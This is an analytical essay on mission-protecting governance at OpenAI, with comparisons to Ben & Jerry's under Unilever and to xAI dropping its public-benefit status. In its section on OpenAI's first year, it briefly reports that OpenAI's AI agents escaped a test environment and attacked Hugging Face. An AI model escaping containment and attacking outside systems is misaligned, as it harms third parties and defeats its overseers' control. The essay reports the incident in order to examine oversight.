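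A formal override would have been more orderly, but it would not have saved the board, and it might not have saved the company from the crisis. A vote of investors takes time to organise, and the staff could have left while it was under way. An override protects investors only if enough employees are willing to wait for the result.

A further problem was that OpenAI's nonprofit was a charity whose charter dedicated its property to charitable purposes, so investors could hardly elect its directors to protect their own profits. A workable override would have had to leave the nonprofit's board in place but end its control of the commercial arm. Somebody would then have had to decide what the charity should receive for losing that control.

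### The case that acceptance matters more than votes

Other writers took the episode as evidence that formal powers matter less than whether staff and funders will accept their use. Verfassungsblog (2026) called it the first stress test of OpenAI's governance and concluded that corporate rules can only partly restrain the profit motive. Scientific American's *OpenAI’s Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity* went further and described the nonprofit as "entirely beholden to ruthless capitalism".

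The facts support the first of these better than the second. The board had the votes and still lost, so its formal powers were not enough. But it had done little to win acceptance. It gave no specific reasons in public. *The CEO Is O̶u̶t̶ In* reports that Shear, the chief executive the board had just appointed, threatened to resign unless it showed him evidence of wrongdoing. Sutskever later called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had relied heavily on what Murati told him, without checking it with the other people he named in his memo. He had also not expected the employees to feel strongly either way.

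The board might have kept its decision in place if it had prepared its case, told its main funder in advance and chosen a successor the staff trusted. Witnesses at the 2026 trial blamed bad legal advice, while experts whom Atkins (2026) consulted thought poor governance was a more likely cause. Both explanations suggest that the result was avoidable, which would make the episode weak evidence that investors always defeat a guardian board.

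The episode is also an imperfect test of what happens when a guardian acts for safety, because, as Stokel-Walker noted, an independent review traced the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and not to concerns about AI safety. Employees who rejected a vague complaint about candour might have reacted differently to evidence that a particular model was dangerous, or they might have reacted the same way, since their jobs and shares would still have been at risk.

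### Whether a higher threshold would have stopped the dismissal

Requiring a bigger majority, a common response to a contested vote, would have made less difference on OpenAI's six-member board than it seems.

| Threshold, as a share of all six directors | Votes needed | Would the four votes have been enough? |
|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 4 | yes |
| Two-thirds | 4 | yes |
| 75% | 5 | no |
| 85% | 6 | no |

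Under a 75% rule, Altman and Brockman could have blocked the dismissal together. But if Altman could not vote on his own job, the four votes against him would have been 80% of the remaining five, enough to dismiss him.

The higher threshold would also have needed to cover the removal of directors. Otherwise the four could have used their simple majority to remove Altman and Brockman from the board first, then dismissed Altman as CEO by four votes to none. They could also have amended the bylaws to remove the threshold, unless that amendment required the same higher vote.

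None of these rules would have changed what happened after the vote. The employees did not object that four votes out of six were too few, and the independent directors' unanimity did not persuade them. The two-thirds rule that OpenAI adopted in October 2025 for dismissing its chief executive counted only directors who were not employees. All three such directors in 2023 voted to dismiss Altman, so the dismissal would have met that rule.

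## OpenAI since October 2025: the Foundation's consent and the two-thirds rule

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI completed a restructuring that gave its investors ordinary shares. The nonprofit whose board had dismissed Altman in 2023 became the OpenAI Foundation, and the commercial arm became a PBC called OpenAI Group. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation then owned 26% of OpenAI Group, Microsoft owned about 27%, and other investors and current and former employees held the remaining 47%.

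The Foundation controls OpenAI Group's board through OpenAI's Class N common stock, which nobody else holds. Class N gives the Foundation the sole right to appoint the directors, and it requires OpenAI Group to get the Foundation's written consent for certain decisions. If stockholders elected the directors in the usual way, the other owners could outvote the Foundation by almost three to one.

OpenAI's first plan, proposed in December 2024, was much weaker and would have given the nonprofit no more control than any other minority stockholder, according to Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), written by legal advocates and a former OpenAI employee who had campaigned against the plan. Because the nonprofit was a charity, the attorneys general of California, where it operates, and Delaware, where it is incorporated, could challenge the deal. The Delaware Attorney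 General (2025) had opened a review in October 2024 and hired the investment bank Moelis as financial adviser. Her aims included keeping the nonprofit in control and putting its safety mission ahead of profit. In April 2025 a group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), OpenAI complained of "serious misconceptions", but by October it had accepted 20 conditions.

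### What needs the Foundation's consent

The Foundation's agreement with the California Attorney General (2025) lists six acts for which OpenAI Group needs the Foundation's prior written approval. For some of them, the Foundation must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it consents.

| Act that needs the Foundation's consent | Does California get 21 days' notice? |
|---|---|
| Amending OpenAI Group's Corporate Governance Guidelines | no |
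| Amending the charter article that states the mission | yes, if the mission changes |
| Agreeing to or completing a "Deemed Liquidation Event" or a sale of material assets | yes, if control of OpenAI Group changes |
| Issuing more Class N shares | not for the issue alone |
| Issuing or creating other stock that votes on the election of directors, with exceptions for Class B stock | yes, if it takes a charter amendment that materially reduces Class N's rights |
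| Changing the charter or bylaws, by merger or otherwise, in a way that harms Class N disproportionately | yes, if it is a charter amendment that materially reduces Class N's rights |

A deemed liquidation event is usually a merger or sale of control that a charter treats as if the company had closed and paid out its owners.

The rules on new shares protect the Foundation from dilution. If the Foundation held one Class N share and OpenAI Group could sell nine more to Microsoft, Microsoft could choose the whole board. But without the Foundation's consent, OpenAI Group may issue Class B stock to pay for an acquisition and may authorise more Class B. Those exceptions would be pointless unless Class B had some say over directors. Since the Foundation alone appoints directors, Class B probably votes on removing them.

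The rule against harming Class N covers changes made by merger "or otherwise", so OpenAI Group probably could not escape it by converting into a company in another state, which is how The Trade Desk escaped its two-thirds rule. Because the rule includes the word "disproportionately", a change that hurt every class equally might not need the Foundation's approval.

The list doesn't include hiring or dismissing the chief executive, borrowing, or selling stock that has no vote on directors. It doesn't mention giving up PBC status by name either, but OpenAI Group could hardly do that without amending the article that states its mission.

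A separate contract gives the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the Foundation's board, an "effective approval right" over OpenAI Group's actions on safety and security. The committee can halt a model's release even if the company's own risk thresholds would allow it. OpenAI Group's charter also requires its directors to consider only the mission on safety and security matters, whereas directors of an ordinary PBC must balance the mission against stockholders' financial interests.

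Stockholders cannot end the Foundation's Class N rights without its consent, however many of them agree, so OpenAI has no equivalent of the override that Anthropic announced in 2023. The rights last as long as the Foundation holds the Class N stock, and the Foundation's board decides whether to give up that stock.

### Who else can remove a director

Only the Foundation can appoint OpenAI Group's directors, but stockholders can also remove them. Not For Private Gain reports that the charter allows removal by a two-thirds vote of the stockholders, although stockholders other than the Foundation may not remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months.

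The Foundation's ordinary shares help it protect directors in such a vote. The figures below are based on two assumptions: every share carries one vote, and the two-thirds threshold is measured against all votes.

| | October 2025 | After the March 2026 funding round |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | 26% | 22.3% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 23.1% |
| Everyone else | 47% | 54.6% |
| Share of votes outside the Foundation needed to remove a director it supports | 90% | 86% |

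The 2026 column follows an estimate by Not For Private Gain (2026), which assumes that the whole $122 billion round bought new shares and that neither the Foundation nor Microsoft took part. In both columns, the remaining investors and employees together fall short of two-thirds, so they cannot remove a director if both the Foundation and Microsoft object.

This protection would disappear if the Foundation sold its ordinary shares. Bracy and Aguilar (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, pointed out that the Foundation could sell all of them and still control the board through Class N. It would still control appointments, but the buyers would gain the votes it now uses to defend its directors. The Foundation will probably sell some shares eventually, because it plans to pay for its charitable work with them.

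Even then, stockholders could not take over the board. It has nine directors, so they could remove up to three in a year, and the Foundation would choose all three replacements. If they removed a director for delaying a profitable model, the successor might be just as cautious. *Not For Private Gain* nevertheless argued that the removal power weakened the Foundation's control, because stockholders could use it against directors they saw as too focused on the mission.

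### What the attorneys general can enforce

Anthropic's 2023 design let a large enough majority of stockholders override the trustees for any reason. At OpenAI, two public officials provide the outside check, and they can act only if the Foundation breaks charity law or the terms it accepted. Their job is to hold the Foundation to its mission, so they will give little help to investors who think it is too cautious.

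If the Foundation's directors decided to let OpenAI Group's stockholders elect the board, they would first have to give California's attorney general 21 days' notice. The 21 days start only once the notice contains all the material facts, and the attorney general can hire experts at the Foundation's expense. He has no veto under the agreement, so once the period ends, the Foundation can consent to the change unless he has persuaded it to stop or gone to court.

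The San Francisco Superior Court hears disputes under the agreement, and the attorney general keeps his general powers over charities. Not For Private Gain argued that the attorneys general could in principle intervene if the Foundation kept directors who undermined the mission, or if the Safety and Security Committee let a dangerous model through for commercial reasons. A clear breach, such as a missed notice, would be much easier to prove than a bad motive behind a technical judgment.

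Delaware set out nearly the same terms in a Statement of No Objection, but only California must receive notice before a headquarters leaves the state. Jennings, the Delaware attorney general, told the Financial Times that her office was "not shy to go into the courtroom". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, promised to keep "a close eye" on OpenAI.

The Foundation and California's attorney general can end their agreement only if both consent in writing. A later attorney general could give that consent, and the agreement does not require a public hearing first.

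Some of the most important protections are in documents that the attorney general did not sign, such as OpenAI Group's charter and the contract that gives the Safety and Security Committee its approval right. The Foundation must give him advance notice of material changes to the committee's authority and promptly send him material amendments to the contract. OpenAI could therefore change these protections without his approval, but it would have to tell him.

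The agreement also requires members of a Foundation committee to be available to meet the attorney general's office twice a year, and senior OpenAI Group staff to be available to meet it every quarter. Bonta's decision not to object depended on OpenAI having given him accurate and complete information, and he reserved all his rights. Bracy wrote in July 2026 that Bonta's office, replying to a public records request, had confirmed an ongoing investigation into OpenAI.

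California Attorney General Bonta said in *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) that the concessions would ensure that OpenAI prioritised safety and used charitable assets for their intended purpose. Obsolete's *The end of OpenAI's nonprofit era*, by a journalist who obtained and published OpenAI Group's charter, called the protections "modest but meaningful". It noted that the restructuring had removed the caps on investors' profits, which might eventually have brought the nonprofit trillions of dollars.

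### The vote to dismiss the chief executive

The attorneys general's conditions omit one of the most important new rules. It became more widely known in May 2026 through David Schizer's analysis for the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, in which he accused OpenAI's leaders of abandoning its charitable mission. Musk lost the case (Grinstein, 2026, *OpenAI confidentially files paperwork for IPO*).

*OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (Drecksler, 2026), an item in the trade newsletter Shopifreaks, summarises Schizer's analysis. Under bylaws adopted in October 2025, two-thirds of OpenAI Group's non-employee directors must agree before the company can dismiss its chief executive. Previously, a simple majority of the nonprofit's board was enough. This account is brief and second-hand, so the bylaw's exact wording could change some of the calculations below.

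The new rule raised the threshold and moved the decision to a different board. Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the Safety and Security Committee, sits only on the Foundation's board, so he can no longer vote on Altman's job.

OpenAI Group had seven directors at the time of the trial, and Altman was the only employee among them. David Vélez, head of the digital bank Nubank, and Robin Vince, head of the bank BNY, joined the board in July 2026.

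| | At the trial, May 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Directors of OpenAI Group | 7 | 9 |
| Non-employee directors | 6 | 8 |
| Votes needed to dismiss Altman | 4 | 6 |
| Votes needed under a simple majority of the whole board | 4 | 5 |
| Non-employee directors who can block a dismissal | 3 | 3 |

With seven directors, the two-thirds rule made no difference if everyone voted, because four votes were both two-thirds of the six non-employees and a majority of the full board. The rule mattered only if some directors were absent, because a simple majority of those present could then be as few as three votes.

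The two-thirds rule has protected Altman more since the board grew. Two-thirds of eight is 5.33, so six directors, or 75%, must agree to remove him. He still needs three allies to stay, but he can now find them among eight people instead of six.

Drecksler reported Schizer's view that Altman would need only two directors besides himself to block his dismissal. That would fit a rule requiring two-thirds of all seven directors, under which dismissal takes five votes and Altman can vote for himself. It does not fit a rule that excludes employees, because four of the six remaining directors could have dismissed him over the objections of the other two. On the present board, dismissal takes six votes under either rule and Altman needs three allies to block it, so the discrepancy matters less than it did in May.

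OpenAI had grounds for requiring broader agreement to dismiss a chief executive, because in 2023 four directors dismissed Altman without warning and nearly lost the company's staff. Excluding employees from the vote also prevents a chief executive from voting on their own dismissal or relying on subordinates on the board. But dismissing the chief executive is one of a board's strongest powers, and any three of the eight can now block it.

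Critics see the rule as a way to entrench management. Drecksler cited a 2024 finding by ISS, which advises investors on how to vote, that the share of S&P 500 companies with supermajority rules had fallen to just over a third. Those rules usually apply to votes by stockholders, so they are only loosely comparable to a rule for votes by directors.

### Whether the Foundation could avoid the two-thirds rule

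OpenAI says the Foundation can replace OpenAI Group's directors "at any time". The limit of one-third a year applies to other stockholders. The Foundation could therefore remove directors who refused to dismiss Altman and appoint people who would dismiss him.

If five of the eight non-employee directors want to dismiss Altman and three do not, the five are one vote short of two-thirds. But all eight also sit on the Foundation's board, along with Altman, Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and former Anthropic trustee. If Kolter or Christiano joins the five, they have a majority of six of the Foundation's 11 votes. They can then replace one of the three objectors on OpenAI Group's board with somebody who agrees with them, and the dismissal passes by six votes to two.

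| Non-employee directors in favour | Votes also needed from Kolter and Christiano | Objectors to replace |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | none | none |
| 5 | one of them | 1 |
| 4 | both | 2 |
| 3 | not enough even with both | – |

These calculations assume that the Foundation decides by a simple majority, as its 2016 bylaws provided, and that Altman votes for himself. If the two-thirds rule counts only directors in office, the Foundation might not need to fill the seat once one objector is gone, because five of the remaining seven directors is 71%.

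The two-thirds rule therefore slows a determined majority of the Foundation's directors but does not stop it. The majority would need several steps instead of one vote, and would have to explain why it removed a colleague as well as the chief executive. Altman's supporters could use the delay to organise, as the staff did within days in 2023. The directors would also need to believe that each step served the mission, as their legal duty to the Foundation requires.

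Altman's allies could use the same route. If six Foundation directors supported him, they could remove critics from OpenAI Group's board before a vote. The Foundation's power to appoint directors is therefore a good defence against a chief executive only if the people using it are independent of him.

### The same people on two boards

Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors also sit on OpenAI Group's board. These nine are supposed to oversee the company on the charity's behalf while also helping to run it.

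For example, if OpenAI Group wanted to sell a large part of its technology, nine people would consider the sale for the company. The same nine could then approve their own proposal as the Foundation's directors. Kolter and Christiano could object, but they would lose nine votes to two.

Not For Private Gain concluded in 2025 that if the overlapping directors were loyal mainly to OpenAI Group, the Foundation's power to hire and fire them would be "effectively meaningless" and would mostly protect them from large stockholders such as Microsoft. CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California* (2025) reported that OpenAI had not responded to questions about what would keep the Foundation independent.

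Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor who has studied OpenAI's structure, thought the settlement was stronger than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that for directors who sit on both boards, "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

Agreement between the two boards is little evidence of oversight when nearly the same people make both decisions. OpenAI defends the overlap as a way to avoid "fragmented governance" and to help the mission and the business advance together. With separate boards, outsiders who meet a few times a year may notice a problem later than directors who know the company's plans, and distrust between the boards could leave the company unable to act.

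Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, defended the structure more broadly in *Built to benefit everyone* (Taylor, 2025), calling it "the strongest representation of mission-focused governance in the industry". He wrote that the Foundation's stake, then worth about $130 billion, would grow with the company and pay for work on health and on making society more resilient to AI. He added that talks with the attorneys general had led to several changes that made OpenAI better.

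The stake gives the Foundation a great deal of money for its mission, but also a financial interest in the decisions it oversees. Anthropic's trustees are not supposed to have such an interest. The Foundation will receive extra shares if OpenAI Group's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. Not For Private Gain raised the concern that this would favour speed when caution might be safer for the public.

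In September 2026, Not For Private Gain listed six directors with business ties of their own. Altman has invested in OpenAI's partners and suppliers. Taylor runs Sierra, which builds chatbots on OpenAI's models, and Adam D'Angelo runs Quora, whose Poe service is a large OpenAI customer. Vélez and Vince run companies that buy from OpenAI, and a firm connected to Adebayo Ogunlesi is a partner in a $30 billion data-centre fund.

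Five of those six are among the eight directors who would vote on dismissing Altman, and any three of the eight can block it. We can't infer from business ties how a director would vote, and a customer might well want a different chief executive. But the agreement lets OpenAI Group's board decide whether such ties compromise the independence of its own members.

California required some separation between the two boards. The head of the Safety and Security Committee may not sit on OpenAI Group's board, and within a year "at least one current [Foundation] director" besides that person had to serve only on the Foundation's board. The Foundation appointed Christiano to its board on September 9, 2026, seven weeks before the deadline. He also joined the committee and became a non-voting observer on OpenAI Group's board.

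*OpenAI Report Card*, published a year after the agreement, judged that this met the minimum requirement but not the intent. Whether it met even the minimum is debatable. OpenAI had said that a second Foundation director would "transition" to serving only there, which suggests that someone would leave OpenAI Group's board. Instead, it added a new director to the Foundation and left all nine overlapping directors in place. If "current" means a director who was already serving in October 2025, Christiano does not qualify.

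Christiano's appointment still matters because he has spent much of his career working on the risk that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and he once led alignment research at OpenAI. He and Kolter could also cast the deciding votes if the other nine were closely divided.

### The first year under the agreement

Not For Private Gain went through 20 of OpenAI's commitments just before Christiano's appointment and gave each a status.

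| Status, September 2026 | Number of commitments |
|---|---|
| Compliant | 5 |
| Presumed compliant | 8 |
| Partially compliant | 1 |
| Potentially noncompliant | 3 |
| Uncertain or not yet due | 3 |

The largest group contains promises that OpenAI seemed to be keeping but that outsiders mostly could not check, including the Foundation's six consent rights. The coalition had seen no sign that OpenAI Group had done any of the six acts without the Foundation's consent, and found that the company had not amended its charter since the restructuring.

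The clearest evidence that the Foundation uses its powers is Kolter's testimony at the Musk trial. He said the Safety and Security Committee had twice formally asked for a delay to a model and had caused other delays by requesting more information. He reported no resistance from the company. However, OpenAI has not explained what the delays were for, and the committee has not had to show publicly what it would do if the company refused.

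A harder test came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part. OpenAI took a week to realise that its own models were responsible. In June, its staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped.

OpenAI assigned the Safety and Security Committee to oversee its investigation. The coalition Not For Private Gain wanted to know whether the committee had heard about the earlier warning signs. If the committee had not, its power to halt a release would have been little use, because the agents did the damage during testing. The coalition thought the incident also raised doubts about whether OpenAI Group was considering only the mission in its safety and security decisions.

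The committee's members are part-time directors, and there was no public sign that they had staff of their own to oversee the company. In March 2026 the Foundation made its first full-time hires, a chief financial officer and a director of operations, and was looking for an executive director. Asked at the trial about staff for safety research, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described OpenAI Group as the part that "ensures safety".

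Under the California agreement, OpenAI Group must provide the staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree, the Foundation's board decides. If the committee lacks help, that may therefore be the Foundation's own choice.

OpenAI's procedures also leave the first decision with management. Stokel-Walker reported that under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for judging dangerous capabilities, the chief executive or somebody he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI last updated the framework in April 2025, before the restructuring, so the framework does not describe the committee's power to halt a release that its thresholds would allow.

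Publishing a few documents could settle many of these doubts. Not For Private Gain asked for the contract that defines the committee's approval right, the 2024 board resolution that set out its authority, and an account of how directors deal with their two sets of duties. OpenAI must publish a report on its progress towards the mission at least once a year, and the first was due soon after the coalition's update.

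### Pressure to settle the terms before a listing

OpenAI announced on June 8, 2026, that it had confidentially filed for a stock market listing, a week after Anthropic (Law360, *OpenAI Joins Anthropic In Confidentially Filing IPO Plans*). In August its chief financial officer told employees that it would be a public company in 2027 or sooner.

Ten state attorneys general, led by Montana's, had already written to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asking it to look closely at the company, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026). They were concerned about Altman's personal investments in companies that did business with OpenAI. State pension funds would probably have to buy OpenAI's shares once the company joined the stock indexes they follow.

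EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 organisations, asked the SEC to pause the listing or attach conditions until OpenAI explained how its governance could affect investors. Bracy, a member of the coalition, warned that buyers might not realise they were buying shares in a company controlled by a charity that is legally bound to put its mission ahead of the share price. The charter does not define the "safety and security" decisions in which only the mission counts, so investors cannot tell how often their interests might be set aside.

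By September 2026, OpenAI had shown no public sign of starting to revise the Foundation's rights. It may need fewer changes than Anthropic did, because its investors already hold ordinary stock. But OpenAI would need the Foundation's consent to give Altman and other executives a share like Anthropic's Class F if that share carried a vote on electing directors. A share that carried a vote only on removing directors might fall outside that rule. The Foundation could then object only if the new share counted as disproportionate harm to Class N, and a holder with two-thirds of the votes could remove three directors a year.

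Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to confirm that the Class N powers and the committee's contractual rights would survive a listing, and asked the Foundation to publish any approval it gives in the process. Nine of the 11 people deciding on that approval would also be directors of the company seeking it. If Kolter and Christiano could not persuade some of the nine to refuse, only the attorneys general could still object. They would have at least 21 days to object to changes that materially reduce the Class N rights.

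## Two contrasts: Ben &amp; Jerry's independent board and xAI's dropped purpose

Anthropic's Trust and OpenAI's Foundation each hold shares that elect directors, so neither has to rely on an owner's promise to vote for its candidates. Ben & Jerry's independent board did rely on such a promise, which Unilever made when it bought the ice cream maker in 2000. The two sides agreed on no way to end the arrangement, and the board lasted 25 years before the owner replaced nearly all of its members. Elon Musk's AI company xAI had a public purpose in its legal status but no separate body to defend it, and it dropped that purpose after about 14 months.

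### A board the owner agreed not to control

Unilever (2000) valued its purchase of Ben & Jerry's at $326 million. It bought every share through Conopco, its American subsidiary, but the merger agreement gave Unilever only a minority of the seats on Ben & Jerry's 11-member board. Co-founder Ben Cohen attached a copy of the agreement to his court statement, *Declaration of Ben Cohen* (2022).

| Directors | Seats | Who chooses them | Who can remove them |
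|---|---|---|---|
| Class I (independent) | 7 | sitting Class I directors | Conopco, only if most of the class asks in writing |
| Class M | 2 | a company called Meadowbrook Lane at first, then sitting Class M directors | Conopco, only if most of the class asks in writing |
| Class U | 1 | Conopco | Conopco |
| Chief executive | 1 | Conopco, after consulting a board committee | Conopco, once the job ends |

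Directors served one-year terms, and Conopco had to elect whoever each class nominated. The seven Class I directors could therefore win any board vote on their own and keep choosing their own successors. Ronald Soiefer, Unilever's chief counsel at the time, called perpetuity the feature that "really distinguishes this deal".

Ben & Jerry's independent board had primary responsibility for the company's social mission and the integrity of its brand. A majority could stop the chief executive from launching a product, changing product standards, approving marketing or licensing the trademark if it reasonably judged that the step would damage the brand. Unilever kept control of finance and operations, had the last word on the annual business plan, and could dismiss the chief executive, even for siding with the board. The board could stop a chief executive from using cheaper ingredients, for example,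 but could not dismiss one who kept trying.

The agreement had no expiry date for the board, no price at which Unilever could buy its way out, and no procedure for dealing with a board that went wrong. A failsafe like Anthropic's would have been useless here because Unilever, as the sole shareholder, would always have had enough votes to trigger it. The parties would have needed some other trigger, such as an arbitrator's ruling.

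They did agree on a way to end one commitment, Ben & Jerry's donations to charity. The company had to give at least $1.1 million a year, adjusted for prices and sales, but after ten years it could stop if the work of the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, a separate charity, was no longer "reasonably acceptable to Unilever".

The agreement was also weak on enforcement. Individual directors could sue over appointments and removals. But the agreement gave only the companies that had signed it the right to sue over the board's powers over the social mission, and Unilever owned all of those companies after the sale.

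### The West Bank and the first lawsuit

For two decades the board and Unilever kept most of their disagreements private. The former directors and the foundation describe some of them in Ben & Jerry's Foundation's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2026), their brief in the later lawsuit. They write that the board kept a Vermont factory from being closed and resisted cheaper ingredients.

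In July 2021 Ben & Jerry's announced that it would stop selling ice cream in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. Unilever had fought the independent board's resolution for a year, according to Legal Newsline. Several American states then sold their Unilever holdings. Gioino (2026) reported in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* that Unilever's market value fell by between $20 billion and $26 billion over the following months. Other news may have contributed to the fall, which was at least 60 times what Unilever had paid for Ben & Jerry's.

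Unilever responded in June 2022 by selling the brand's Israeli business to Avi Zinger, the local licensee. Ben & Jerry's sued within days to block the deal, arguing that it violated the merger agreement (Fortune, 2022). The agreement gave the board a veto over licensing by the chief executive. Unilever had made this deal itself, so the veto may not have applied.

The two sides settled in December 2022, and Zinger kept the rights. Unilever promised to respect the board's authority, give $5 million to groups chosen by the board's chair, and pay $2 million a year for at least ten years to Canaan Fair Trade, which works with Palestinian farmers. The settlement repeated the division of powers that had caused the dispute, and the two sides were back in court within two years.

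### The second lawsuit

The directors sued again in November 2024, accusing Unilever of blocking a call for a ceasefire in Gaza and threatening to dismantle the board. They later alleged that Unilever had also suppressed a post critical of Donald Trump and removed the chief executive, David Stever. Unilever denied censoring Ben & Jerry's and said Stever had resigned voluntarily, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Narrows Ben & Jerry's Lawsuit Accusing Unilever of Silencing Social Activism* (2026), a Reuters report.

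The former directors also allege that the head of Unilever's ice cream business told Stever in 2024 to fix his board or lose his job. No court has ruled on that allegation. But an owner that cannot remove a board has a reason to pressure the person who carries out the board's decisions.

### New rules on who could serve

In December 2025 Unilever spun off its ice cream brands as the Magnum Ice Cream Company and kept a stake of just under 20%. Within ten days, Magnum changed the rules for Ben & Jerry's board.

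The new rules barred anyone who had served more than nine years. That ruled out three directors, including the chair, Anuradha Mittal, who had joined in 2008. Magnum also accused her of serious misconduct. In January, Magnum told the court that the other three independent directors had also left the board because they had not agreed to compliance training (bbc.bm, 2026). Only the chief executive and a Unilever appointee remained.

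| Magnum's step | What the merger agreement provides |
|---|---|
| Nine-year limit, counting past service | one-year terms, with no limit on how many |
| Directors must accept a code of conduct | directors must abide by Unilever's code of business conduct |
| Refusing a seat to Chris Miller, whom the independent directors had nominated | Conopco must elect the candidates each class nominates |
| Company appoints three new Class I directors | sitting Class I directors choose the candidates |

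Magnum's case is strongest on the code of conduct, because directors always had to accept one. The former directors object that the new code went much further and would have given Magnum control over their personal phones and social media.

The nine-year limit is harder to defend. The agreement bars "ineligible" directors but defines them as people on the board in 2000 who obstructed the sale. Magnum argued that it had lawfully amended the bylaws, that the directors were disqualified rather than removed, and that they had given up the right to object by accepting earlier bylaw changes in 2022. The former directors replied that a promise not to remove them means little if a bylaw can produce the same result, and that the 2022 changes included no term limit.

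Their first reply is persuasive, but judges sometimes go by a transaction's form rather than its effect, as in the ruling on The Trade Desk's conversion.

### What the court decided

In April 2026 the former directors asked for an emergency order shortly before a board meeting. Judge Kevin Castel refused because they had waited nearly four months, according to benjerry1, a newsletter that supports the former directors. But he ordered both sides to exchange evidence quickly.

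On August 21 Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims and part of an eighth. He ruled that neither the independent directors nor the foundation could sue on behalf of Ben & Jerry's. DairyReporter's *Judge dismisses most of Ben & Jerry's claims against Unilever* (2026) quoted him acknowledging that the board's authority was "in tension" with the limits on its power to sue. But he held that the agreement's list of the directors' powers was exhaustive and did not include suing for the company.

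Under the ruling, only Ben & Jerry's itself, which Magnum owned, could bring most of the complaints. Two claims over missed payments survived, as did the directors' challenge to the new eligibility rules. The ruling did not settle whether Unilever had censored anyone.

Ben & Jerry's board had wide powers, but nobody independent of the owner could enforce most of them. In a Delaware purpose trust, an enforcer solves this problem. At OpenAI, California's attorney general can go to court over the Foundation's agreement with the state.

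Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's announced three new Class I directors, found through an executive search. ESG Post's *Ben & Jerry's appoints three independent directors to strengthen social mission governance* named them as the civil rights lawyer Nora Benavidez, Michael McAfee of the research and advocacy organisation PolicyLink, and Eva Schulte of the environmental group Friends of the San Juans. Cohen told Wells-Spackman (2026), in *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn in corporate saga*, that the company had added them improperly. A company spokesperson answered that the appointments gave Ben & Jerry's the right governance under the merger agreement.

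Under the agreement, sitting Class I directors fill vacancies in their class, but there is no rule for replacing them if the class becomes empty in the decades after the merger. The agreement has such a rule only for the short period before the merger closed, when the remaining directors could have named independent replacements.

The new directors may well defend the social mission, since all three come from advocacy or public-interest work. But they hold three of five seats and can nominate their own successors. If their appointments stand, choosing the independent directors once will have been enough for the owner to shape the board for years.

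### Whether an exit would have kept the peace

Daily Journal's *When 'mission protection' meets M&A reality* (2026) reported that corporate lawyers were asking whether the structure had ever been built to last. It lasted two decades while the board's decisions cost Unilever little. Once the costs rose, Unilever had no agreed procedure for ending or revising the board's role. Unilever and the board instead fought over the sale of foreign rights, the chief executive's job and the rules on who could be a director, and each dispute led to a lawsuit.

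The foundation's experience is a reason not to expect too much from an exit clause. By its own count, it received over $68 million in 24 years. Unilever then ordered its first audit, and the funding stopped. The merger agreement allowed an exit under certain conditions, but the parties still went to court over whether Unilever had met them. A rule based on a vote count would have been easier to apply than one based on whether a charity's work is "reasonably acceptable".

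Fortune (2026) reported that Cohen's "Free Ben & Jerry's" campaign is now pressing Magnum to sell the company. A sale could end this conflict, but a new owner would have to decide which of the old promises to accept.

### How xAI gave up its public purpose

X.AI Corp. registered in Nevada on March 9, 2023, according to *Filing History* (2023) on SilverFlume, the state's business portal. It was a benefit corporation, Nevada's equivalent of Delaware's PBC, with the stated aim of making "a material positive impact on society and the environment". Under Nevada law, it was supposed to publish a yearly report on that impact, according to The Decoder.

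xAI ended this status in May 2024. The evidence is in records filed with Nevada's secretary of state, which MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada* described in 2025, following a report by CNBC. Musk was suing OpenAI at the time for abandoning its own founding mission.

Hardly anyone outside xAI seems to have noticed the change for at least a year. In May 2025, Fortune (2025) still listed the company as a public benefit corporation. Musk's lawyer described it the same way that month in a court filing against OpenAI, according to a news summary on Dailymotion. The advocacy group Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology eventually found the state filings. xAI had never published the impact reports expected of it.

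Nevada requires a two-thirds stockholder vote to give up benefit-corporation status, while Delaware has required only a simple majority since 2020. The extra votes are easy to find in a young private company. A founder with 60 of 100 votes needs only seven more from early investors, and a founder with 70 needs none.

Raising the threshold to 90% would help only if holders of more than 10% of the votes wanted to keep the public purpose and were willing to oppose the founder. Early investors often buy shares because they trust the founder, and they may also expect to make more money without the extra duty. The people the purpose was meant to benefit had no vote.

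A guardian could have made a difference at xAI even without a veto. If the company had owed a trust five days' notice, or an attorney general 21 days', someone outside management would have known about the change before it took effect.

### Ice cream and AI

Ben & Jerry's was a small part of Unilever, and its board could take a political position that pleased some of its customers while Unilever's shareholders bore most of the cost. A guardian at an AI company oversees the main business, so its decisions affect people who invested in that company, usually knowing about the guardian. A conflict like Unilever's is therefore less likely to surprise the owners, but each decision can cost them far more, because delaying a major model threatens the company's main source of income.

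An AI company's staff also have more power than Ben & Jerry's staff. OpenAI's employees reversed their board's decision within days by threatening to leave, and the company could not have replaced them quickly. Ben & Jerry's depends more on its brand and recipes, which the owner keeps when employees resign.

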